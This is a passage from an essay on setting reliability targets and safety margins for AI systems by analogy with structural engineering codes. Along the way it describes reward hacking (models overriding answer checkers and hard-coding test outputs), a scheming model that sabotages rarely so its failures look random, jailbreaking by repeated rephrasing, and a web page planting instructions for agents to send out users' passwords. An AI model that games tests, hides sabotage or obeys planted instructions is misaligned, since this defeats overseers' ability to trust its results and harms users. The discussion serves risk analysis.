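Other researchers have sorted failures by intent. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) separated intentional failures, which an active attacker causes, from unintentional ones. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind grouped risks by who, if anyone, is the adversary. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI system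 running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A fourth category, structural risks, covers harm that arises between many parties with no single one at fault.

Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They left mistakes out of their plan because they think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. If they are right, a calibrated safety margin would address the smaller part of the risk of severe harm.

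The reliability calculation treats load and strength as unrelated, so a developer needs to know whether the load tends to fall where strength is low. The calculation doesn't directly depend on intent, which is also hard to establish. Three questions about the source of the load, meaning the user, document, data stream or anything else that places the demand on the system, help to settle whether load and strength are related.

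- Does the source know where the system is weak?
- Does it gain from the failure?
- Can it adapt after seeing results?

A failure counts as adversarial when its source gains from it and either knows the system's weak points already or can find them by trying again. Knowledge alone is not enough, since a bridge inspector knows exactly where a bridge is weak but gains nothing from its collapse. Gain alone is not enough either, because a customer may profit when a chatbot quotes too low a fare after one ordinary question.

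| Failure | Knows the weak points? | Gains? | Adapts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model invents a fact in reply to an ordinary question | No | No | No | Non-adversarial |
| An agent confuses two folders and deletes the wrong file | No | No | No | Non-adversarial |
| The input data shift after a hospital buys a new scanner | No | No | No | Non-adversarial |
| A user crafts a prompt to get past a model's safeguards (a jailbreak) | Often | Yes | Yes | Adversarial |
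| An attacker plants an instruction in a web page for agents to read | Often | Yes | Yes | Adversarial |
| An AI system schemes, hiding its behaviour to pursue aims of its own | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Adversarial |

Whether a failure counts as adversarial depends on its source as well as its type. A new scanner changes the input data, so the developer needs new statistics, but nobody chose the change to defeat the model. If criminals alter their spending because a bank's fraud detector has begun to block them, the input data also shift, but this shift is adversarial.

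A scheming AI system helps decide when its failures happen. It could behave well whenever it detected a test and misbehave when it judged that nobody was watching. Shah and colleagues define misalignment more broadly than scheming, including models that have learned an "instinctive" bias and models that cause harm without trying to hide it. A fixed bias that shows up equally in tests and in use could count as non-adversarial, even though Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment.

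### Reward hacking

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, with a program scoring each attempt. Reward hacking occurs when the agent finds an unintended way to score well. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the agent is often optimising the objective exactly as its designers specified it. The cause is sometimes a flawed scoring rule and sometimes a bug in the training environment that lets the agent bypass the task even though the rule is reasonable.

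Researchers have classified reward hacking in opposite ways. Siva Kumar and colleagues list it among unintentional failures, since nobody is attacking the system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the learning system as having an "adversarial relationship with its reward function". The agent may be powerful, while the reward function is fixed and cannot respond to attempts to game it.

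By the screening questions, training counts as adversarial toward the scorer but not toward the eventual user. The training process starts without information about the scorer's weak points, but it reinforces flawed solutions that score well, and each round adapts to the last.

The search can leave models with lasting habits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three small Qwen models in an environment where they could cheat, and the models also cheated more on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Between 5% and 40% of the HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests showed signs of an exploit. In the training environment, the models had overridden the program that checked their answers, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers into their code. They had apparently learned a general tendency to exploit the score rather than one particular trick.

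Models vary widely in how often they do this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested tried to obtain answers instead of deriving them, mostly on the hardest problems, and called this a learned shortcut. A developer who estimates the rate on easy tasks will therefore underestimate it for an envelope that includes hard ones.

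The habit is hard to measure because ordinary incompetence can look the same. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as sorting or filtering in a database. Hidden tests combined those features, as real users would. *SpecBench* calls the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests the reward hacking gap.

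Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap grew by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size was only a rough predictor. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, which is plainly an exploit. Other agents wrote features that worked separately but failed to share information. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that some of what Zhao and colleagues call hacking is poor software.

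For calibration, a developer can separate training from use. Scores on tests that the agent trained against, or could see while working, are poor evidence of strength because the agent may have fit them. After training, the model's remaining shortcuts are fixed. If users bring ordinary tasks, the developer can use hidden tests to estimate how often those shortcuts cause failures, much as engineers estimate how often a steel mill produces a weak beam. This no longer works if the agent can see its score during use and keep trying until the score rises, because it is then searching for shortcuts again.

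### Users who rephrase a refused request

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot what dose of a drug is lethal, and the chatbot refuses. The nurse explains the reason, asks again and gets an answer. Someone planning a poisoning could send the same messages. Both gain if the chatbot answers, and both adapt their wording to its last reply, so the screen treats both as adversarial sources, even though answering the nurse may not be a failure.

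Repetition alone makes a refusal more likely to fail. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a refusal, a user who makes 50 attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who reports the 1% figure has measured how well the refusal holds against a single message, but it has to hold for the whole conversation. Users who learn from each refusal will probably succeed more than 40% of the time.

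A developer can measure part of this from records of ordinary use. Most people presumably give up after a few attempts, and the number of attempts has a distribution like any other load. Statistical methods can also describe what happens within a conversation. Pan and colleagues cite research on dialogue under adversarial pressure in which an abrupt change in meaning sharply raised the chance that the model's next answer would contradict its earlier ones.

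Those records provide little evidence about the most persistent users. Shah and colleagues similarly note that a bad actor may put in much more effort than developers do when they test safeguards by trying to misuse their own models. Successful wordings also spread online, so a user who tries only once can submit a prompt refined over hundreds of earlier attempts. The developer can reasonably include a few casual retries in the conditions a calibrated claim covers, but should treat a sustained search for a wording that works as an attack.

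### Planted instructions met by chance

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to compare prices for office chairs, and one of the web pages it reads contains hidden text telling agents to send their user's saved passwords to an address. The employee has no bad intent, and the attacker has never heard of the employee. From the company's point of view, coming across that page is bad luck.

The chance of failure is the chance that the agent encounters a planted instruction multiplied by the chance that it then obeys, and the comparison holds only for the first of these. A company could estimate the chance of an encounter by scanning the pages its agents visit, although attackers could raise it by planting more instructions. The chance that the agent obeys depends on wording that the attacker chose, possibly after trying many versions on the same commercial model. Because the instruction comes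 from the attacker and not the employee, the failure is adversarial even though the agent encountered the instruction by accident.

Some text misleads agents even though no attacker wrote it. A software guide may tell the reader to delete a folder before installing an update, and an agent asked only to summarise the guide may delete the folder. The guide's author gains nothing from this and never tested the wording on agents. The agent's records might look similar if an attacker had planted the instruction, so investigators need to find out where the text came from.

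When a developer cannot tell whether an incident was adversarial, they should count it as adversarial. If they are wrong, the system gets some protection it didn't need. Wrongly counting an adversarial incident as non-adversarial is worse, because the estimated failure probability then holds only until someone deliberately looks for the weakness.

### What inconsistent errors reveal

It would be convenient if developers could recognise accidents from the pattern of errors alone. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied that pattern by giving models the same task many times. They divided the error into two parts:

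Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, as when it chooses the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers defined incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about a model's attitudes to matters such as being shut down. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question or repair. They also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

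In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions often require longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median length and found that the longer half was substantially more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

Model size had a less regular effect. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, up to the 32 that the researchers tried, but averaging cannot undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

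Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. Their conclusion does not cover badly chosen training objectives. Reward hacking would appear as bias, and they argued that it therefore deserves relatively more attention.

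Within weeks, RobertM (2026) criticized the work in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argued that a model with very little error could score as highly incoherent and still competently pursue a harmful goal. He also considered the results on model size mixed at best. For the Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. He also objected that the researchers had basically assumed that AI systems would not scheme.

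Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post and revised it. The revised summary by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship with model size as "inconsistent". Sohl-Dickstein defended the result on task length as extremely robust. He also replied that a scheming AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want.

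The length result may have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a short argument can plausibly support fewer of the available answers than a long one can. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, not the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that the term "incoherence" lumps together agents that lose track of earlier information, agents that fail to check for danger and agents with faulty values. It proposes repeating the safety information just before the agent acts. If the agent then behaves correctly, it had lost track of the information.

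The coding experiment shows why Sohl-Dickstein's reply about schemers is incomplete. The researchers scored each software test as 1 if the agent's code passed and 0 if it failed. If the code passes in a share p of the attempts, their formula gives:

Error = 1 − p  
Bias² = (1 − p)²  
Variance = p(1 − p)

Dividing variance by error leaves p, so the incoherence on a single test is the pass rate. An agent that passes 24 times out of 30 scores 0.8. An agent that writes good code in 29 attempts out of 30 and deliberately sabotages the other would score 0.97, so its sabotage would look almost entirely like random error. A schemer shows up as bias only if it misbehaves most of the time, and one that hopes to avoid detection has good reason to misbehave rarely.

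A jailbreak can also produce inconsistent failures. If a crafted prompt gets past a model's safeguards in six out of 30 attempts, the model's responses are inconsistent, but an attacker still chose the prompt. Consistent errors can occur without an adversary, as when a model with a large bias gives every customer the same wrong fare. The Hot Mess results give developers some reason to treat failures on long, ordinary tasks as chance events with a rate they can estimate. To decide whether a particular failure belongs in that estimate, developers still have to find out whether the input came from ordinary use or from an attacker.

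## Setting a target failure probability

The targets for the American building factors came from a survey of existing designs, which gave a β of 3.0 for gravity loads and 2.5 for wind. Committees and regulators have also set targets by weighing the cost of extra safety against the cost of failure, by capping the risk of death, or by requiring a new technology to do at least as well as what it replaces. For an AI system, the comparison is often with a person doing the same task. With any of these methods, the developer also needs to state the period the target covers.

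### The period a target covers

The Eurocodes, Europe's common building codes, give each target for both one year and fifty years. *Target Reliability Levels in Present Standards* (Holický, Marková and Sýkora, 2014) lists the values from EN 1990, the Eurocode that contains the general rules. The table adds the nominal failure probabilities.

| Consequences of failure | Examples | β, one year | Probability in one year | β, fifty years | Probability in fifty years |
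|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Grandstands, public buildings | 5.2 | 1 in 10 million | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 4.7 | 1 in 770,000 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Low | Farm buildings | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |

For an ordinary building, a β of 4.7 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million each year. The building lasts fifty years only if it survives every one of them. If failures in different years are independent, the probability of failure over the whole period is:

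1 − (1 − 0.0000013)^50 ≈ 0.000065

That is about 1 in 15,000, which corresponds to a β of 3.8. The two figures therefore describe the same building over different periods. An engineer who used 3.8 as the target for a single year would design a building with about a 1 in 280 chance of failing within fifty years, fifty times the intended risk. The other two rows of the table match less well. For example, fifty years at a β of 5.2 gives about 1 in 200,000, not 1 in 120,000.

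The conversion works best when the load causes most of the uncertainty, because each year brings new storms and snow, while a building's strength stays much the same. If a foundation is strong enough to survive its first year under a steady load, it will probably survive the next 49. Holický and colleagues explain that for masonry, foundations and underground structures, the fifty-year probability can be close to the one-year probability. They repeat an earlier suggestion that 3.8 over fifty years corresponds more closely to 4.5 over one year than to 4.7, because complete independence between years is unrealistic.

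AI systems raise the same issue, with tasks in place of years. Suppose the agent that clears old files has a one in a million chance of deleting the wrong file on each task, and the company gives it 1,000 tasks a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong deletion in a year is about 31%. If they all come from one fixed flaw, such as confusing folders whose names begin with the same twenty characters, the company may see no errors or a long run of them. A target for an AI system therefore needs to specify a number of tasks as well as a period, and the developer needs to know whether errors share a cause.

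### Matching accepted practice

Nowak and Kaszyńska reason in *Target Reliability for New, Existing and Historical Structures* that if a class of structures has had no reported problems, the code used to design it is adequate and possibly cautious. A committee can then take the lowest β it calculates for those structures as its target. This method doesn't require estimating the cost of a collapse or putting a monetary value on a life.

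Old design formulas contain cautious simplifications that nobody has measured, sometimes called hidden safety. Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, also points out that most of the error from these simplifications cancels out if a committee uses the same model to calculate β for the old and new designs, and the simplifications affect both equally. The committee still can't tell whether the old level of safety was right.

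Setting a target from past practice also requires choosing which old designs to copy. Nowak and Kaszyńska calculated the reliability index β for the bending of bridge girders designed under older American rules and got values from 1.90 to 4.07, or nominal failure probabilities from about 1 in 35 to 1 in 43,000. For girders that share their load with others, they recommend a target of 3.5 over fifty years. They would lower the target by 1.0 for an existing bridge, because strengthening it costs far more than adding material to a new design. This raises the nominal failure probability from 1 in 4,300 to 1 in 160.

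Even a published target may have no clear link to practice. Köhler could find no document explaining how the Eurocode's writers chose the target of 4.7. It is high compared with earlier national codes, and in his calculations, designs that followed the Eurocode's safety factors did not reach it. *Calibrating Partial Factors* (Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora, 2019) also reports that the recommended factors deliver less reliability than EN 1990 requires. The targets are minimums for every design in one annex of the code and averages for a committee to aim at in another.

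### Balancing cost against consequences

Engineers can usually buy more safety with more material. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, writes the total expected cost in its simplest form as:

C_total = C_b + P × C_f

C_b is the cost of building, P is the probability of failure and C_f is the cost of a failure. Extra material raises C_b and lowers P. In the best design, another dollar of material would reduce the expected loss, P × C_f, by exactly one dollar.

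Suppose $20,000 of extra steel would cut a building's annual failure probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. To compare a single payment with an annual risk, Köhler multiplies the payment by the interest rate plus the rate at which structures become obsolete. With 3% interest and a fifty-year life, which adds 2%, the total rate is 5% and the steel costs $1,000 a year. Because it lowers the annual failure probability by 0.00009, the steel is worth buying if a collapse would cost more than about $11 million. Spending another $20,000 to cut the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million would be worthwhile only if a collapse would cost more than about $111 million.

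The best target therefore depends on the consequences of failure and the cost of safety. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group that publishes model rules for probabilistic design, used calculations of this kind to set the one-year targets in its *Target Reliability*.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
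| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

JCSS rounds the probabilities and treats the middle cell as the most common case. It defines the consequence classes by the ratio of total cost (construction plus failure) to construction cost. Consequences are minor if the ratio is below 2, moderate from 2 to 5, and large from 5 to 10. Above 10, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built.

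The current edition of ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability, contains the same table, which Köhler (2025) still taught as current in *Target Reliability II*. The 1998 edition gave targets for a structure's whole life.

| Relative cost of safety | Small consequences | Some consequences | Moderate consequences | Great consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 (1 in 2) | 1.5 (1 in 15) | 2.3 (1 in 90) | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) |
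| Moderate | 1.3 (1 in 10) | 2.3 (1 in 90) | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.8 (1 in 14,000) |
| Low | 2.3 (1 in 90) | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.8 (1 in 14,000) | 4.3 (1 in 120,000) |

A β of 0 means a 50% chance of reaching the limit state. This is tolerable when the effect is temporary, such as a floor sagging under a crowd and springing back afterwards.

The standards' targets for ordinary buildings differ widely when converted to a fifty-year period. The Eurocode's 3.8 allows a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The JCSS annual figure of 4.2 becomes about 3.2, or 1 in 1,500, if the years are independent. The 1998 ISO standard's 3.1 allows about 1 in 1,000, and the American 3.0 for gravity loads about 1 in 740. Some of the gap comes from the calculations behind the targets, because committees assume different distributions for loads and strengths. A target only makes sense together with its model,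 so a developer can't simply copy a target from a building code.

Safety also costs more when loads and strengths are more uncertain. Under the margin formula for a single safety factor, raising β by 1 increases the required ratio of strength to load by 11% if the combined coefficient of variation is 0.10, but by 49% if it is 0.40. JCSS therefore recommends a lower target β when either load or strength has a coefficient of variation above 0.40, and a higher one when both are below 0.10. An AI developer whose measurements vary widely could use this reasoning to justify a lower target β, although better measurements might make the system safer at lower cost.

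A short service life also justifies a higher annual failure probability. Vrouwenvelder explains that this is because the best lifetime failure probability is roughly the same for short-lived and long-lived structures. The owner of a temporary structure has less time to benefit from money spent on safety. For structures that will last less than about ten years, JCSS allows a reduction of half a class or one class. Developers often replace AI models within a year or two, so a purely economic calculation would justify accepting more failures per year from a model than from a bridge.

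The main difficulty is putting a price on failure, especially when people may die. *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization* (2021) warns that different ways of pricing deaths lead to inconsistent targets, and therefore to too much or too little spending on safety. Köhler suggests inferring the cost of failure from existing codes, assuming that current practice is about right on average, but the resulting target then still depends on past practice.

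### Capping the risk to people

Minimising cost can also lead to a design that is too dangerous for the people inside it. Nielsen, Fischer and Barnardo-Viljoen note in *Deriving target reliabilities from the LQI* that the JCSS targets do not guarantee acceptable life safety, because they come from minimising monetary costs. Many regulators therefore limit the risk of death, whatever the economic optimum.

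*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews limits on acceptable risk in other industries. Many regulators cap the risk to any one person at about one in a million per year. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such levels, many industries require operators to reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. American aviation rules limit the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

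Limits for large accidents vary much more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The Dutch nuclear rule permits a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident with 10 deaths, but only 1 in a billion for an accident with 1,000 deaths. For 100 times as many deaths, the permitted probability is 10,000 times lower, so the rule treats one large disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same total number of deaths.

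ISO 2394 derives its minimum from what a society can afford to spend on saving one more life. Suppose a collapse in the steel example would kill ten people. The first $20,000 of steel lowers the annual failure probability by 0.00009, which saves an average of 0.0009 lives a year. Köhler puts the amount for the United States at about $2.8 million per life, at 3% interest, which makes the lives saved worth about $2,550 a year. That is more than the $1,000 a year the steel costs, so the standard would require the steel even if the owner expected to lose money on it. The second $20,000 would save lives worth only about $255 a year, so the standard would not require it.

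The same calculation uses about $48,000 per life for Mali, where the first purchase of steel would be worth only $43 a year. Köhler stresses that these amounts measure a society's ability to pay for safety, not the value of a person. But the method can allow a more dangerous building in a poorer country, whereas a fixed limit of one in a million gives everyone the same protection. A company that offers one AI system worldwide would have to decide which society's ability to pay to use in the calculation.

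How strict a limit is also depends on which dangers it covers. American regulators once limited each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. Engineers do the reverse in a failure budget, where they divide the total failure probability they will allow among the ways a system can fail. If regulators applied the one in a million limit to each AI system separately, a person exposed to 100 such systems could face a total risk of 1 in 10,000.

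Annual limits on risk to people do not loosen when a product has a short life. In Vrouwenvelder's comparison, the limit on human risk sets the target for short-lived structures, and the economic optimum sets it for long-lived ones. An AI system that can kill someone and will be replaced next year is like a short-lived structure, so the limit on human risk would probably set its target.

### Matching human performance

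New technology often takes over work that people or older machines already do, and a regulator can use their safety record as the target. European transport rules contain such a principle, GAMAB (the French initials for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art.

For driverless cars, the corresponding principle is called positive risk balance. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. A car that causes some crashes no human would cause can still meet this standard if it prevents a greater number of others.

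This target is easy to explain, avoids putting a price on a life, and starts from a risk that people already live with. But a positive balance overall can leave some people worse off. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year, 60 among people in cars and 40 among pedestrians. If driverless cars cut the deaths in cars to 30 but raised pedestrian deaths to 50, the total would fall to 80 while walking became more dangerous. A regulator could prevent this by requiring an improvement for each group.

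A target based on human driving also depends on which drivers are counted. The average human record includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a driverless car could beat it and still be worse than a sober, rested driver. A fair comparison also has to cover similar roads and weather. Fatal crashes are rare per mile, so proving an improvement takes a very large number of miles.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that, for other AI systems, some developers compare a model with human performance, while others compare it with their own previous model, competitors' models or an earlier state of the world. Human performance at a given task changes slowly, but the other baselines can shift with every release. If a company accepted each new model that was no more than 10% riskier than the last, ten releases could raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level without any single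 increase looking serious.

Comparing failure rates per task can also miss the effect of higher volume. Suppose office staff delete the wrong file once in 2,000 requests and an agent does so once in 4,000. If the company gives the agent ten times as many requests because the agent is cheap, it will lose five times as many files. A staff member who makes a mistake may also notice and stop, while many copies of an agent can repeat the same mistake at once. A developer who uses the human record as a target should therefore compare total harm over a period as well as harm per task.

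### Nominal probabilities and real collapses

The JCSS targets leave out human error, as Galambos's calculations do, and they apply to structures as designed, not as built. A β of 4.7 therefore does not predict that 1.3 in every million office buildings will collapse each year. Köhler considers it a misconception to treat a failure probability as a property of the structure. The figure depends on the analysis, and an engineer who made different assumptions would calculate a different one for the same beam.

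Most collapses involve gross errors, which are serious mistakes in design, construction or use that put a structure outside the assumptions of the calculation. A designer may leave out a load, or a tenant may fill an office with heavy machinery. When the European codes were new, the engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argued that too much attention to safety factors hid the real risk of failure. In their view, adjusting the factors affects cost and everyday performance, but gross error is the greatest danger to the public.

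Suppose, for illustration, that gross errors cause 10 collapses per million buildings each year, and variation in loads and materials causes another 1.3. The observed collapse rate would be almost nine times the nominal rate, even if the reliability model were perfect. Raising β until the nominal rate fell by 90% would reduce the total only from 11.3 to about 10.1 per million. Halving the number of gross errors instead would reduce it to 6.3.

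Engineers' first reply is that β still ranks designs consistently, so a committee can use it to find beams weaker than the rest or material that adds little safety. This works if gross errors are about equally common among the designs. An unfamiliar structure could have a higher β than a conventional one and still be more dangerous, because its designers are more likely to overlook something.

Köhler's optimisation supports this reply. The best amount of steel depends on how much adding a little more lowers the failure probability, not on the total probability. If a contractor forgets to connect a beam, making the beam slightly thicker will not stop it from falling. The risk from that error is the same for every thickness under consideration, so leaving it out of the calculation does not change the best thickness. The argument fails for errors that extra strength protects against, such as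 a modest underestimate of the load.

The other reply is that engineers deal with gross errors by different means. JCSS makes its targets conditional on quality assurance, including supervision of design and construction. Engineers also try to make buildings robust, so that local damage, whatever its cause, does not bring down the whole structure. Vrouwenvelder acknowledges that the study of human error and the calculation of structural reliability are still separate. A building can meet its β target and pass its inspections without anyone having calculated its total risk of collapse.

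### Errors in specification and use of AI

In an AI system, the closest counterparts of gross error are a wrong specification and an untested use. Suppose a company tells its file-clearing agent to delete everything that nobody has opened for two years, but the drive contains tax records that the company must legally keep for seven. The agent follows the instruction and deletes the records. The developer could run any number of tests of how often the agent confuses two folders without finding this problem. Those tests would also miss a failure that arose because an employee used the agent on a customer database that the developer had never tested it on.

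Errors in how people instruct and use AI agents may well account for most of the total risk. Builders work from detailed drawings, and most office buildings get used as offices. But users often give AI agents instructions in a sentence or two, and the same general-purpose model may do accounting in one company and answer patients' questions in another. Making an agent more reliable on the tested tasks does not correct a bad instruction, and it may lead people to trust the agent with tasks nobody has tested.

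As with buildings, the remedy is mostly checking. Before the agent starts work, someone who did not write the instruction can compare it with the company's legal duties. Software can block the agent from folders outside its operating envelope, and backups can make a wrong deletion reversible. The developer can then set a target for the remaining errors and state that the target depends on these safeguards being in place.

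AI developers don't have decades of satisfactory designs to take that target from, but the other methods can work for ordinary tasks. Suppose asking staff to confirm each deletion costs 10 cents of their time and cuts wrong deletions from 1 in 1,000 requests to 1 in 10,000. Confirmation is worthwhile if a wrong deletion costs more than about $111, which it may not if backups make files easy to restore. The company could also set its employees' error rate as the highest it will accept from the agent. If the agent controlled medical equipment, the company would first have to set a limit on the risk of death.

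### Risk thresholds for AI

Most proposals for AI targets concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and focus on severe harm. Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. For example, a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model may be able to do before its developer must add safeguards.

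Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. To connect the two, a company would trace the steps from a capability to a harm and estimate the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high. They prefer that regulators set the risk thresholds, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

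They see several advantages. A limit in deaths or dollars lets a company compare very different dangers and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Choosing the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A limit also leaves developers free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule prescribing particular safeguards might soon be out of date.

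The main objection to setting a target is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Severe AI incidents have been rare, so the estimates depend on models and expert judgment. A firm limit may also tempt companies to produce low estimates, which are hard to disprove with so little evidence. General-purpose models have so many uses that a regulator would have to decide which consequences a developer must answer for. People also disagree about how to weigh deaths against scientific or economic benefits. Koessler and colleagues answer that any company releasing a model already makes this trade-off implicitly. Because the estimates are poor, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now but not determine them.

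Much of this objection applies to rare catastrophes and to harm that criminals or terrorists cause with a model. It is weaker for common accidental failures. A company whose agent handles 1,000 file requests a day can estimate how often it deletes the wrong file, and could reasonably use a numerical target to decide whether to keep using the agent. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative target of less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. That is within the range that regulators use elsewhere, but no developer could confirm that it had met the target by counting such events.

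In February 2026, *Open Problems* reported that frontier developers still mostly relied on capability thresholds. Some stop development or withhold a model when it reaches a threshold, while others apply a particular set of safeguards. The thresholds show that harm is possible, but often not how likely it is. Companies also rarely explain how they combine separate risks into a judgment about the whole model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 addressed likelihood, but partly in words instead of numbers.

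European rules leave developers similar freedom. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) must define acceptable risk, in numbers or in words, and add a safety margin for gaps in testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that might fail. *Open Problems* found that developers' thresholds often lacked such a margin. For high-risk AI systems, the EU AI Act will require developers to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't state a probability. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, and every manufacturer must design to it.

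## Modelling load and strength for an AI system and computing a margin

After defining failure and choosing a target, a developer needs to measure load and strength on the same scale. For a steel beam, both are bending moments. For an AI agent, the measure of load with the best data is task length, the time a human expert needs to do the task. The matching measure of strength is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a given probability of success.

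METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI agents, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR does not call it a strength or derive safety factors from it, so treating it as structural strength is only an analogy. Item-response theory, which is used in the statistics of exams, is a close parallel. It gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the gap between them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied that theory to METR's data, with AI models as the students and software tasks as the questions.

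Suppose a company wants to give software jobs to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Nobody will review the results, and the company wants at least 99 jobs in 100 to succeed. It needs to know the longest job it can safely hand over.

### From time horizon to safety factor

METR's current suite contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid times, it uses an expert's estimate. The agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

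Task length therefore measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. The company has to account for the number of jobs separately.

METR models the probability of success, p, as a logistic function of k(ln h − ln t), which is the same as:

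p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon, and k is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. (METR writes the slope as β, but k avoids confusion with the reliability index.) When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success:

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^k

The ratio h/t is strength divided by load, so it is the safety factor on task length. Solving for it gives:

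h/t = (p / (1 − p))^(1/k)

METR's analysis of March 2026 put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, according to METR's data file as quoted in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The ratio of the two horizons is 10.3. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the slope is ln 4 / ln 10.3, or about 0.6. With this slope, the formula gives the factor for any other target.

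| Required success rate | Safety factor on task length | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 10 | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 40 | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 140 | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 2,260 | 19 seconds |
| 99.9% | 110,000 | 0.4 seconds |

By this calculation, the company can hand over only jobs that would take an expert 19 seconds or less, and few software jobs are that short.

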